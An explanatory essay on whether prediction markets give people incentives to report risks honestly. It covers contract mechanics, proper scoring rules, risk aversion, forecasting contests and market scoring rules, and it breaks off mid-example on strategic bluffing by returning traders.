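# Prediction markets as incentives for honest and calibrated reports of risk

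## What a prediction market is, and what counts as an honest report of risk

A prediction market is an exchange where people bet on future events by buying and selling contracts. Most are event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Until the outcome is known, the contract's price moves between $0 and $1 as people trade. Traders and journalists commonly read this price as the probability of the event, so 30 cents means a 30% chance.

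Regulators, insurers and company boards need to know how likely bad outcomes are. They depend on people who know more than they do, and those people often have reasons to distort what they report. A prediction market pays them for being right, in the hope that the money also makes them honest. Whether it does depends on many conditions.

### One trade, from purchase to payout

An exchange might list a contract that pays if a river passes the five-metre mark on an official gauge before the end of June. The exchange keeps an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell, with the number of contracts on offer at each price. If the best offer to buy is 38 cents and the best offer to sell is 42, a trader who puts the chance of a flood at 50% might enter an order to buy 100 contracts at 40 cents. The order stays in the book until somebody accepts it.

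A second trader, who puts the chance at 30%, accepts. He pays 60 cents each for 100 "no" contracts, which pay a dollar if the river stays below the mark. The exchange now holds $100, $40 from her and $60 from him, and owes all of it to whichever of them turns out to be right. Both expect to profit, because she paid 40 cents for a contract she values at 50 and he paid 60 cents for one he values at 70. Onlookers read the 40-cent trade as a 40% chance, which is also how Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* explains a 40-cent contract.

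Suppose it then rains for a week and the price climbs to 55 cents. She can sell immediately for a profit of $15, regardless of the river's later level. Or she can wait for settlement, which is the ruling on whether the event happened and the payment that follows. If the gauge passed five metres, she collects $100, a profit of $60 before fees. Otherwise, she loses her $40. Being able to sell early makes it easier to bet on distant events and also lets traders profit from price changes alone.

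Someone has to rule on the outcome, and the two largest exchanges do this differently. Kalshi, an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (the US derivatives regulator), files rules for each contract in advance, specifying the body whose official figures count and the result that triggers payment. On Polymarket's main exchange, which runs on a blockchain, someone proposes an answer, and it stands unless someone else challenges it within a set time. Holders of a digital token vote on disputes.

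Under either system, traders are paid according to the ruling, which can differ from what people saw. In 2025, traders on Polymarket traded more than $237 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit before July. Many news outlets described his clothes at a NATO summit as a suit, but the contract settled as "no" on the grounds that credible reporting had not reached a consensus.

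### From Iowa to Kalshi and Polymarket

People were betting on public affairs by 1503, when a record described wagering on the next pope as an established practice. Modern research markets began with the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa opened for the 1988 presidential election for teaching and research. Each trader could risk at most $500. From about 1990, the economist Robin Hanson argued for similar markets on scientific and policy questions. In 2003 he published a design in which a program always quotes a price, so a trader can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side. That same year, the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on Middle Eastern politics, which Hanson had worked on, after critics called it a market in terrorism futures. Polymarket, founded in 2020, used a version of Hanson's design until late 2022, then switched to an order book. Kalshi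 won a court case in October 2024 that let it list contracts on elections.

Trading volume has grown very fast since then. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) puts the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, when the football World Cup ended. Combined volume fell to $45.33 billion in August, of which Kalshi accounted for $37.17 billion, according to *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume falls 15% in August* (The Block, 2026). The fall seems to have been brief, since *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) gives about $142 billion for Kalshi alone over the third quarter, which implies that Kalshi's volume in September was well above its August level.

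These totals overstate how much money people spend, because the usual measure counts every contract at its face value of $1, whatever the buyer paid. Someone who spends $20 on contracts at 2 cents each adds $1,000 to the volume. Pew Research Center compares the totals with the roughly $14 billion a month that legal American sportsbooks took in 2025. This comparison makes the exchanges look too large, because the sportsbook figure counts the money people staked.

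Little of the trading is about the kinds of risk that worry a safety regulator. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reported that sports contracts and "combos" (bets that pay only if several outcomes all come true) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted only $2.7 billion of trading on that year's American elections, less than two average days of trading in July.

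Institutions trade on Kalshi too, and their trading volume rose from $622.7 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October. The Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that these institutions include firms that stand ready to buy and sell, firms that quote prices on combos, and firms that trade against the habitual mistakes of small bettors. None of those businesses depends on knowing a particular hazard better than other people do. Some trades do protect a business against a real loss. In April 2026, for example, an environmental hedge fund used a Kalshi contract on California's auction of carbon allowances. But the broker who arranged that trade had only about five active clients on the exchange when Chernikova spoke to him.

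### An engineer who believes 2%

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a chemical plant officially puts the chance of a serious accident this year at 0.2%, or one in 500. An engineer there has watched the safety valves stick and believes the chance is 2%, or one in 50. An accident this year is unlikely by either estimate. But if one would cost $1 billion, the average loss is $2 million a year by the official estimate and $20 million by hers. A repair that removed the hazard for $5 million a year would therefore seem worthwhile to a manager who trusted her estimate, but not to one who trusted the official estimate.

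Suppose that she is a self-interested reporter, who gives whatever figure leaves her best off and has neither a taste for lying nor a sense of duty. An engineer who would tell the truth whatever the consequences needs a manager who listens rather than a market. A self-interested one may gain nothing at work by speaking up. Suppose also that an exchange lists a contract on the accident, with prices in tenths of a cent, and that the price starts at 0.2 cents because the other traders rely on the official figure. She can buy 10,000 contracts for $20. She thinks there is a 2% chance that they will bring her $10,000 and a 98% chance that she will lose the $20, so to her they are worth $200 on average, ten times what she paid.

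Her buying raises the price. She takes the cheapest offers first, then the next cheapest, and keeps buying until contracts cost 2 cents, when another purchase no longer looks profitable to her. A trader on a prediction market "reports" a probability by moving the price towards her own estimate, which she never has to state. If she runs out of money when the price is 0.7 cents, onlookers learn only that somebody thinks the official figure is too low.

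### Truthful, calibrated and accurate

Three properties need to be distinguished, because people who write about prediction markets fairly often call a forecaster honest when they mean that her forecasts came true.

A report is truthful if the stated probability equals what the reporter believes, even if that belief is inaccurate. For example, a new inspector who has just read a book about industrial disasters might sincerely believe that each of the 500 plants on his list has a 10% chance of a serious accident this year. If he reports 10% for each plant, his reports are truthful. But they imply about 50 accidents, and if only one happens, they are too inaccurate to use.

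Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It can only be judged over a series of reports, since a single event either happens or doesn't. A forecaster can easily be calibrated by always stating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If rain falls on 80 days out of 400 in some town, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated. She need not be truthful, because she may privately think rain is much more likely on a morning of black cloud and still announce 20%. Her forecasts also don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague who announces 65% on 100 cloudy days, of which 65 turn out wet, and 5% on the other 300, of which 15 do, is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

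The colleague is also accurate, meaning that the colleague's forecasts are close to what happened. A forecast of a single event can be accurate by luck. Suppose a consultant privately thinks it 60% likely that a bridge will have to close for repairs within the year, but he says 1% because his client wants good news. If the bridge stays open, his 1% was closer to the outcome than his real opinion, even though it was a lie. If he makes a habit of this, his calibration will also get worse.

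The engineer's case shows why the distinction has to come first. If she is right about the 2%, no accident happens in 98 years out of 100, and in each of those years the official 0.2% is nearer the outcome than her figure. The chance of ten years without an accident would still be about 82%. Only data from many similar plants could show which figure is right. Over 1,000 plant-years, hers implies about 20 accidents and the official one about 2. So an observer can rarely tell from results whether a report of a tail risk was good, and has to ask instead whether the reporter had any reason to misstate her belief.

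The case for paying forecasters through a market rests on the claim that payment makes their reports truthful. Payment might also improve accuracy by attracting people who know more or by leading traders to gather information. If nobody has inspected the valves, the price will be a poor estimate of the risk even if every trader is truthful.

### The argument in seven premises

The central argument is that, given certain facts about the bet and the bettor, a self-interested trader does best by trading on what she believes.

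1. **The payment rewards true belief.** The rules of payment are such that, judged by her own beliefs, she expects to earn most by acting on them. Statisticians call a payment formula with this property a proper scoring rule.
2. **She cares about the payment in proportion to its size.** Twice the money matters to her exactly twice as much. A 2% chance of $10,000 is then worth the same to her as $200 in her hand.
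3. **She gains nothing by waiting or misleading.** Trading today on what she knows pays at least as well as holding back. It also pays at least as well as betting the wrong way first, so that others follow her and leave her a better price.
4. **She has no stake in the price.** Her salary, her shares in the company and her standing with her manager stay the same whether the contract trades at 0.2 cents or at 2. Anything that a trader gains or loses from the price or the event, apart from her bets, is an outside stake, and the simple argument assumes that she has none.
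5. **She cannot influence the event.** She holds contracts that pay out on an accident, and she has no means of bringing one about.
6. **Her report does not decide whether the bet is settled.** Suppose that the price rises to 2 cents, the managers take fright and close the plant, and the exchange cancels the contract. Her figure then never meets a test, and she never collects on it. The premise excludes cases like this.
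7. **Someone will observe the event and pay the winners.** After a serious accident there will be a body able to say that it happened, an exchange still in business, and enough money to cover what it owes.

Together, the premises are meant to be sufficient for a trader to report honestly. If one fails, the trader may still tell the truth, out of habit or because the temptation to lie is small, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect it. The damage therefore depends partly on the size of the failure. For example, a manager's disapproval and the loss of a career are both outside stakes, but an expected profit of $180 might outweigh only the first. Each premise gets its own test below, starting with the payment rule, the one a reader can check with pencil and paper.

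## Scoring rules that make honesty the best-paying answer

Suppose the plant's insurer asks the engineer directly for the probability of an accident, without using a market. She believes it is p = 2% and reports r, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The insurer cannot see p, so it has to pay her by a formula that uses only r and whether an accident happened. Only some of the formulas that look fair make r = p her best choice.

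An obvious offer is to pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened: $1,000 × r after an accident and $1,000 × (1 − r) after a quiet year. If she reports 2%, she sees a 2% chance of $20 and a 98% chance of $980, worth $960.80 on average. If she reports zero, she sees a 98% chance of $1,000, worth $980. So she earns $19.20 more, on average, by denying the risk altogether. As a fraction of the $1,000, her expected payment is

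p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·r

which is a straight line in r. It slopes down whenever p is below one half and up whenever p is above, so her best report is always 0 or 1. An insurer who made this offer at 500 plants would collect 500 zeros, unless some engineer thought an accident more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the same idea also fails for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

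### Two rules that work

Write S(r, 1) for the payment if the event happens and S(r, 0) for the payment if it doesn't. A reporter who believes p and reports r expects

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever probability p the forecaster believes, no report r gives her a higher expected payment than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one. Strict propriety is the more useful condition, because a flat fee of $100 is also proper, even though it pays her the same whatever she reports.

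According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. His score, written here as a reward, is 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reporter's expected score is

p·[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)·[1 − r²].

Differentiating the expected score with respect to r gives 2p(1 − r) from the first term and −2(1 − p)r from the second, which sum to 2(p − r). This derivative is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p, and negative when r is above p, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster honestly reports p.

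The logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is p·ln r + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r), and the derivative with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). Setting that to zero gives p(1 − r) = r(1 − p), so again r = p. The score is never positive, but a payer can add a fixed sum, or multiply every score by the same positive number of dollars, without changing the best report. Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public forecast world events, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

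### What a false report costs

Subtract the expected score of a report r from the expected score of the truth, and what remains is the price of misreporting. For the Brier score, it is (r − p)². (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, also count the squared gap for the "no" side, which doubles the figure.) For the logarithmic score, it is

p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Take a reporter who believes 60%. By the Brier score she expects to lose 0.04 whether she says 40% or 80%. By the logarithmic score she expects to lose 0.081 if she says 40% and 0.105 if she says 80%, since 80% leaves only a 20% chance for an outcome she thinks has a 40% chance. What the two losses amount to at probabilities as small as the engineer's is a matter for a later section.

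Both formulas are cases of a general result that can be shown on a graph, with the reporter's belief p on the horizontal axis and her expected payment on the vertical axis. Any fixed report r gives a straight line from S(r, 0) at the left edge to S(r, 1) at the right. If the rule is proper, the highest line at each belief is the one for the honest report. The upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a hanging chain. Each report's line is a tangent to this curve, touching it where the belief equals the report and lying below it elsewhere.

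The construction also runs backwards. Draw any strictly convex curve G, take the tangent at r, and read off its height at the two edges:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)  and  S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r).

These payments form a strictly proper rule, and under some technical conditions every strictly proper rule has this form. John McCarthy published a version of this theorem in 1956. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved it rigorously and in greater generality. The expected loss from reporting r when you believe p is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at r. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and the gap is (r − p)². For the insurer's failed offer, the lines all cross at p = ½, and everywhere else the highest line is the one for a report of 0 or 1.

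Under every smooth proper scoring rule, a small lie worsens the expected score very little, because a smooth curve and its tangent almost coincide near the point where they touch. Someone who believes 80% and reports 75% expects to do 0.0025 worse on the Brier score than with an honest report, which is a quarter of a cent for each dollar at stake.

The squared gap can also be read as a trading loss, using a theorem by Schervish that Gneiting and Raftery restate. In this reading, event contracts are on sale at every price between 0 and $1, spread evenly, and reporting r commits a person to buy all those that cost less than r. Someone who believes 60% but reports 80% therefore also buys every contract priced between 60 and 80 cents, and she expects to lose money on each of them. Twice the sum of these expected losses is her expected Brier loss. The logarithmic score corresponds to a different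 spread, with far more contracts priced near zero and near a dollar. The engineer who buys contracts until they cost 2 cents does much the same as the person in this example, so the first premise seems to hold for a trader who takes each offer at its posted price.

### Reporters who dislike risk

The second premise of the derivations so far is that only the average payment matters. Most people are at least somewhat risk-averse and will accept a slightly lower average for a smaller spread. Suppose a surveyor believes a dam has an 80% chance of needing repairs, and his client pays him $100 times his Brier score. If he reports 80%, he receives $96 if the dam needs repairs and $36 if it doesn't, an average of $84 by his own estimate. If he reports 74%, he receives about $93 or $45, and the average falls by 36 cents. Many people would give up 36 cents on average to raise the lower payment by $9.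 If the surveyor has no other money and values money at the square root of its amount, his best report is very close to 74%.

Under the Brier score, a report of 50% pays $75 whatever happens, so risk aversion pulls reports towards the middle. The same preferences would lead the engineer, who believes the risk is 2%, to report almost 6%. On an exchange, the safe choice is not to trade, so risk aversion pulls towards the current price, and she would stop buying before the price reached 2 cents. In *On the Road to Making Science of "Art"*, Karimi and Dimitrov study markets that pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast. They prove that a risk-averse or risk-seeking trader reports her exact belief only if it already equals the market's estimate.

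How much this matters depends on the size of the stakes. If the surveyor has $10,000 in savings and takes them into account, his best report is 79.95%. For someone who thinks about money this way, a bet distorts the report much only if it is large compared with what he owns.

A payer who knew the surveyor's attitude to risk could adjust the formula to cancel its effect. For a payer who doesn't, Karimi and Dimitrov report an earlier result that no rule paying fixed sums gets the truth from everybody. Paying in lottery tickets solves this problem. Hossain and Okui (2009) set out the method in a general form in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, building on earlier proposals. The reporter states a probability r, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The payer then draws a random number evenly between 0 and 1, and the reporter wins a fixed prize if her squared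 error, (r − x)², is below that number. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (r − x)², which is the Brier score.

She either wins the prize or doesn't, and she prefers to win. If her overall chance of winning is q, her expected utility is q times the utility of the prize plus (1 − q) times the utility of going without. This rises linearly with q, however much she dislikes risk, so she wants the highest possible q. By the earlier Brier calculation, she gets it by reporting p.

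It is less clear whether real people behave this way. Hossain and Okui had 153 students at Hokkaido University predict the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they knew, so there was a correct probability to report. Each student made one paid prediction under the ordinary Brier payment and one under the lottery version, and the honest answer earned the same on average under both. Reports came closer to the true probability under the lottery. The results held in a near replication by Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, described in *Replication*. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also found evidence that paying in lottery chances made people report as if they were risk-neutral. But in an older experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, lottery rewards did much worse than money.

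The most awkward evidence comes from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the exact chance, say eight in ten, that a red urn rather than a blue one had been picked, and asked them to report it. The prize was $8, and every student read that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning it. One group also saw the odds of winning for each possible answer. In that group 41.5% of the reports were false, against 21.7% in a group that did not see any odds of winning. When the right answer was not 50%, more than half of this first group's reports were wrong, and the errors tended towards 50%. A third group had a calculator for the overall chance of winning, and 32.5% of its reports were false. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation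 and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias.

So people reported less honestly once they could see the incentives that were supposed to make them honest. Risk aversion does not seem to be the reason, since the students' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. A more likely reason is that a small misreport barely lowers the overall chance of winning. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% but says 70% cuts her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, while her chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue rises from 36% to 51%. She can easily see the 15-point gain on the screen, but she has to do some arithmetic to find that it doesn't make up for what she loses if the urn is red. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning either way.

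Other designs may do better. Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, had people choose between lotteries from a menu in two stages, and got more correct answers and smaller average errors than with the Brier payment. But none of these designs carries over easily to an exchange. Karimi and Dimitrov know of no prediction market that pays in lottery chances, and they cite evidence that people dislike being paid that way. Fortnow and Sami's *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2018) describes an attempt to extend the lottery to a sequence of traders, but expected profits shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows. The scheme's inventors proved that any such scheme must have this defect if it has to work for every degree of risk aversion. Karimi and Dimitrov object that this requirement includes people who would rather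 have one cent for certain than a 99% chance of a million dollars. For markets, the second premise therefore remains an assumption, and it is a fairly good one only when bets are small.

### When only the winner gets paid

Forecasting contests often add up each entrant's Brier scores and give the prize to whoever has the highest total. Such a contest is not proper, even though the Brier score is, because an entrant wants to finish first, and a higher score helps her only if it changes the ranking.

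*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works through the smallest case. A bent coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. One contestant knows which, and the other thinks both are equally likely, so her honest forecast is 50%. Suppose the true figure is 30%. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed contestant reports 0% and the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed contestant wins 60% of the time, but would win only 50% if he reported honestly against the same opponent. The uninformed contestant wins 40% of the time, but would win only 30% if she reported honestly.

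A contest won by the forecaster with the lowest total squared error can reward dishonest reports even when it has many questions, although forecasters commonly believe that the problem fades. Suppose there are 100 coins, each of which lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. An expert knows the favoured sides, and her rival honestly reports 50% for every coin. The rival's squared errors add up to exactly 25. If the expert honestly reports 60%, her total stays below 25 as long as fewer than 45 coins go against her, which gives her about an 84% chance of winning (counting a tie as half a win). If she reports 51% instead, she wins as long as fewer than 50 coins go against her, a chance of about 97%. Her expected score is worse, but it varies much less, so she is more likely to finish ahead of her rival. The organiser then sees winning forecasts of 51% when the expert believed 60%.

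Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging can improve an entrant's chance of winning however many questions there are. In one case, an expert knows that each of 32 or more events has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while the other entrants know nothing. If the others are roughly honest, she has a strictly better chance of winning if she moves all her reports 20 points towards 50% than if she stays within about 4 points of the true probabilities. The gain may be tiny, since an expert with that much more knowledge almost always wins anyway, but an entrant who cares only about winning still has a reason to hedge.

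They also find that two contestants will both report close to their beliefs if each is unsure what the other will say, the scores are variable enough, and each has a realistic chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%. A contestant's chance of winning, plotted against her lead, is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight in the middle, where each extra point of score adds about the same chance of winning. So she tries to maximise her expected score, which under the Brier rule means reporting close to what she believes. The upper bound on the distance between report and belief shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so sixteen times as many questions halve it. But if one contestant is consistently better, more questions also widen the gap between them, and eventually the race is no longer close enough for the result to hold.

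The proof covers only two contestants. In a larger field each entrant must beat all the others, which again favours long shots. Monroe and colleagues cite real contests in which skilled and even winning forecasters exaggerated their beliefs. They suggest that organisers show less of the leaderboard, so that entrants cannot tell how far ahead or behind they are. They also conjecture that such a contest still tends to pick out the best forecaster, even though her forecasts can't be assumed to match her beliefs. An exchange avoids the problem as long as traders care about the dollars they make. A company that runs an internal market with play money and gives a holiday to the top trader recreates it, because its traders are competing for first place.

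### Sincere reports from people who know little

Under a proper scoring rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, even if the belief is inaccurate. An inspector who believes every plant has a 10% risk will therefore expect to do best by reporting 10% for each. He will earn less than a better-informed colleague without anticipating it.

The payment does give people some reason to find out more. Suppose that the weather forecaster from the previous section who always announces 20% now believes it, because she never looks at the sky, and that the town pays $1 times the Brier score. She earns 84 cents a day on average. Her colleague, who looks up and reports either 65% or 5%, averages 90.75 cents, so looking is worth 6.75 cents a day. Since G is convex, information that a reporter can use never lowers her expected score, but the gain may not be worth the effort of getting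 it. If the forecaster would have to climb to the roof to see the sky and wouldn't do that for 6.75 cents, she will stay indoors and go on honestly reporting 20%. The town could pay more, but it would have to guess how much more.

It would also keep paying her 84 cents for a figure anyone could look up. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, points out that a payer can stop this by subtracting the score of a forecast based on what everyone already knows, so that a reporter who adds no information earns nothing. Duplication is harder to deal with when each reporter has a separate contract, because the insurer pays ten times for the same observation if ten engineers have all watched the same valves stick.

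## How a market pays for corrections to the current forecast

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed what he called a market scoring rule, which avoids paying ten engineers separately for the same observation. The engineers share a single forecast, which any of them may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

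### Paying for the change in score

Suppose the forecast stands at r and a trader replaces it with r′. When the outcome x becomes clear, she receives

S(r′, x) − S(r, x)

where S is a proper score, such as the Brier or the logarithmic score. She cannot affect the second term, because someone else chose r. So she does best by making the expected value of the first term as high as possible, and under a proper score that means reporting what she believes. If she agrees with the standing forecast, she can leave it alone and neither gain nor lose. If she believes p, she expects to gain exactly what it would have cost her to report r falsely, which is (r − p)² under the Brier score.

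When several people trade, most of the payments cancel. If the forecast goes from r₀ to r₁ and then to r₂, the first trader receives S(r₁, x) − S(r₀, x) and the second receives S(r₂, x) − S(r₁, x). The S(r₁, x) terms cancel, so the total is S(r₂, x) − S(r₀, x). Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that the same holds for any number of trades, so for a given outcome the sponsor's cost depends only on the opening and closing forecasts. For example, once one engineer has moved the plant's figure from 0.2% to 2% and earned the reward, the other nine have nothing to correct.

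The payment can be negative. An engineer who raises the forecast owes money if the event doesn't happen that year, so the organiser has to collect her possible loss in advance. The easiest way is to sell contracts to her.

### The logarithmic market maker

A program that sells contracts at prices set by a formula is called an automated market maker. The logarithmic version keeps count of the "yes" contracts it has sold, q₁, and the "no" contracts, q₀. It then calculates

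C = b·ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of one more "yes" contract is the slope of C with respect to q₁:

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)).

The sponsor chooses the number b. The larger b is, the more contracts a trader must buy to move the price by a given amount.

If b is $100 and nobody has traded yet, the price is 50 cents. A trader who wants to raise it to 60 cents needs e^(q₁/100) to equal 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she buys 100·ln 1.5 = 40.55 contracts. They cost her 100·ln 2.5 − 100·ln 2 = $22.31, an average of 55 cents each. If the event happens, she gains $18.23, and if it doesn't, she loses the $22.31. The logarithmic score, multiplied by 100, changes by the same amounts when a forecast of 60% replaces one of 50%: 100·ln(0.6/0.5) = 18.23 if the event happens and 100·ln(0.4/0.5) = −22.31 if it doesn't.

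If she believes the probability is 60%, she expects a profit of 0.6 × $18.23 − 0.4 × $22.31, or $2.01, from moving the price to 60 cents. Her expected profit would be $1.50 if she stopped at 55 cents and $1.47 if she went on to 65 cents.

This design needs no matching orders, so it suits companies that want forecasts from a few dozen employees. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) lists Ford, Chevron, Best Buy and General Electric among the firms with markets based on scoring rules.

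Hanson preferred the logarithmic score for questions that depend on each other. For example, a sponsor might want to know the chance of an accident if the sticking valves stay in service. Under the logarithmic rule, a bet on that chance doesn't change the market's estimate of whether the valves will stay in service. Hanson proves that no other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. Covering every combination of events costs the sponsor no more than covering each event separately, but calculating the prices can become extremely hard.

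In a yes-or-no market, a trader with little money still moves the price straight towards her belief, as far as she can afford. But Fortnow and Sami prove that when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as no accident, a minor accident and a serious accident, no smooth scoring rule always makes a trader with a limited budget move the forecasts straight towards her beliefs. Traders with different beliefs may make the same trade, so onlookers cannot work out what either of them thinks. Their remedy requires each trader to deposit her budget first and uses its size to calculate her payment.

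### What the sponsor can lose

The sponsor loses the most when traders become certain of the outcome and are right. The loss is then b·ln(1/r₀), where r₀ is the opening forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. With b = 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, the loss is 100·ln 2, or $69.31, whether or not the event happens.

A market on a rare disaster should open much lower. If it opens at 1 cent, the sponsor can lose at most $1.01 if nothing happens and $460.52 if the disaster does. If 1% is a fair estimate, the average loss is at most $5.60. Hanson shows that this maximum expected cost is b times the entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of the opening forecast, and that sponsors minimise their expected payments by opening at their own best estimate. A sponsor who opened at 50 cents to avoid the $460.52 loss would pay traders $68.31 in every year without a disaster to bring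 the price down to 1 cent, which she could have done herself.

The subsidy also determines how much someone can earn by warning of a risk. If the plant's market opens at 0.2 cents with b = 100, the engineer can raise the price to 2 cents by buying 232 contracts for $1.82. Her expected profit is $2.82, which is hardly enough to make her open an account. If she could buy 10,000 contracts at 0.2 cents, she would expect to make $180. To offer her that much, the sponsor would have to raise b to about 6,400 and have nearly $40,000 ready in case of an accident. A forum post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, recommends setting b according to the importance of the question. It also notes that sponsors will tend to buy too little information, because only the sponsor pays for it but it becomes public.

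### Who pays when there is no sponsor

On blockchain exchanges, the usual market maker is a pool of assets that trades by a fixed formula. Under the constant-product rule, a pool holding x "yes" contracts and y "no" contracts accepts any trade that leaves x·y unchanged. The price of a "yes" contract is y/(x + y). Since one "yes" and one "no" together always pay a dollar, the pool can turn each dollar it receives into one of each.

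Suppose the pool's owner puts in $100, which becomes 100 contracts of each kind. A trader who wants to raise the price from 50 to 60 cents pays $22.47. The program turns her money into 22.47 pairs, adds them to the pool, and gives her 40.82 "yes" contracts. This leaves 81.65 "yes" and 122.47 "no" contracts in the pool and restores their product to 10,000. The logarithmic market maker sold her 40.55 contracts for $22.31, which is almost the same trade.

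The resemblance has a mathematical reason. When the price is r, the pool is worth 100·√((1 − r)/r) if the event happens and 100·√(r/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. A trader gains what the pool loses, so if each price is scored by the negative of the pool's value, her payment is the change in score. This score is also proper. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) cite a general proof by Frongillo and colleagues that prediction markets and such pools are equivalent. However, the pool's owner can lose almost all of her $100, while the logarithmic sponsor can lose at most $69.31. The owner is also typically an investor who hopes that trading fees will cover her losses, rather than someone who wants the forecast.

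An order book has no sponsor or pool, so before fees every dollar that one trader wins comes from another. This creates a puzzle, known as the no-trade theorem, which Milgrom and Stokey published in 1982. Suppose the man who sold flood contracts at 40 cents, because he put the chance at 30%, started from the same view of the river as his buyer, and both reason well. He should then ask why she wants to buy. She may have seen rain upstream, so he raises his estimate. She notices his hesitation and reconsiders hers. They can't both go on expecting to profit from a bet in which one wins what the other loses. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) states that risk-neutral traders with common prior beliefs do not trade at all in a market without a subsidy, however different their information.

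In practice people trade enormous amounts, because many of them bet for fun, out of loyalty to a team, to protect a business or because they overrate their own judgement. Economists call them noise traders, and their losses pay for the information that better-informed traders bring. A World Cup match attracts many more of them than a market on accidents at a chemical plant would. Anyone who relies on the official 0.2% also has good reason to wonder whether a sudden buyer of accident contracts knows something they don't. Fortnow and Sami give an example from the exchange Intrade in January 2012, when the best offers to buy and sell a contract on Barack Obama's re-election were 53.3% and 53.9%. For whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney, they were 15.1% and 99.0%, so an onlooker could learn almost nothing from them about the probability.

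Even when there are enough noise traders, a single well-informed trader has a reason to trade slowly. If the engineer alone knows about the valves, buying a few contracts a day hides her orders among other people's and keeps the price low for her later purchases. A sponsored market maker removes the need for noise traders and can get information from just one trader, but some reasons to delay remain.

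### Traders who can come back

The third premise of the central argument was that a trader gains nothing by waiting or misleading. Under a market scoring rule, this holds for a trader's only or last trade, because the payment for that trade is all she has to consider. A trader who can come back also has to consider how her first trade will affect the way others trade, because she may be able to profit from their mistakes.

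Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two traders, Alice and Bob. Each tosses a coin that the other can't see, and a contract pays if both coins land heads. Suppose that the coins are fair, the price opens at 25 cents, b is 100 and both traders are honest. The first to trade moves the price to 50 cents after heads and to zero after tails. The first trader expects to earn $21.58 and the second $34.66. A head is worth more to someone who knows how the other coin landed, so each would rather trade second.

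Suppose Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again, and that Alice has tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. Trading honestly earns her $28.77. If she instead buys as though she had heads, she pushes the price to 50 cents and loses $40.55 on that trade. If Bob also has tails, he takes the price to zero, and she can't recover the loss. If he has heads and trusts her, he drives the price towards a dollar, and she can bet against it at a very large profit.

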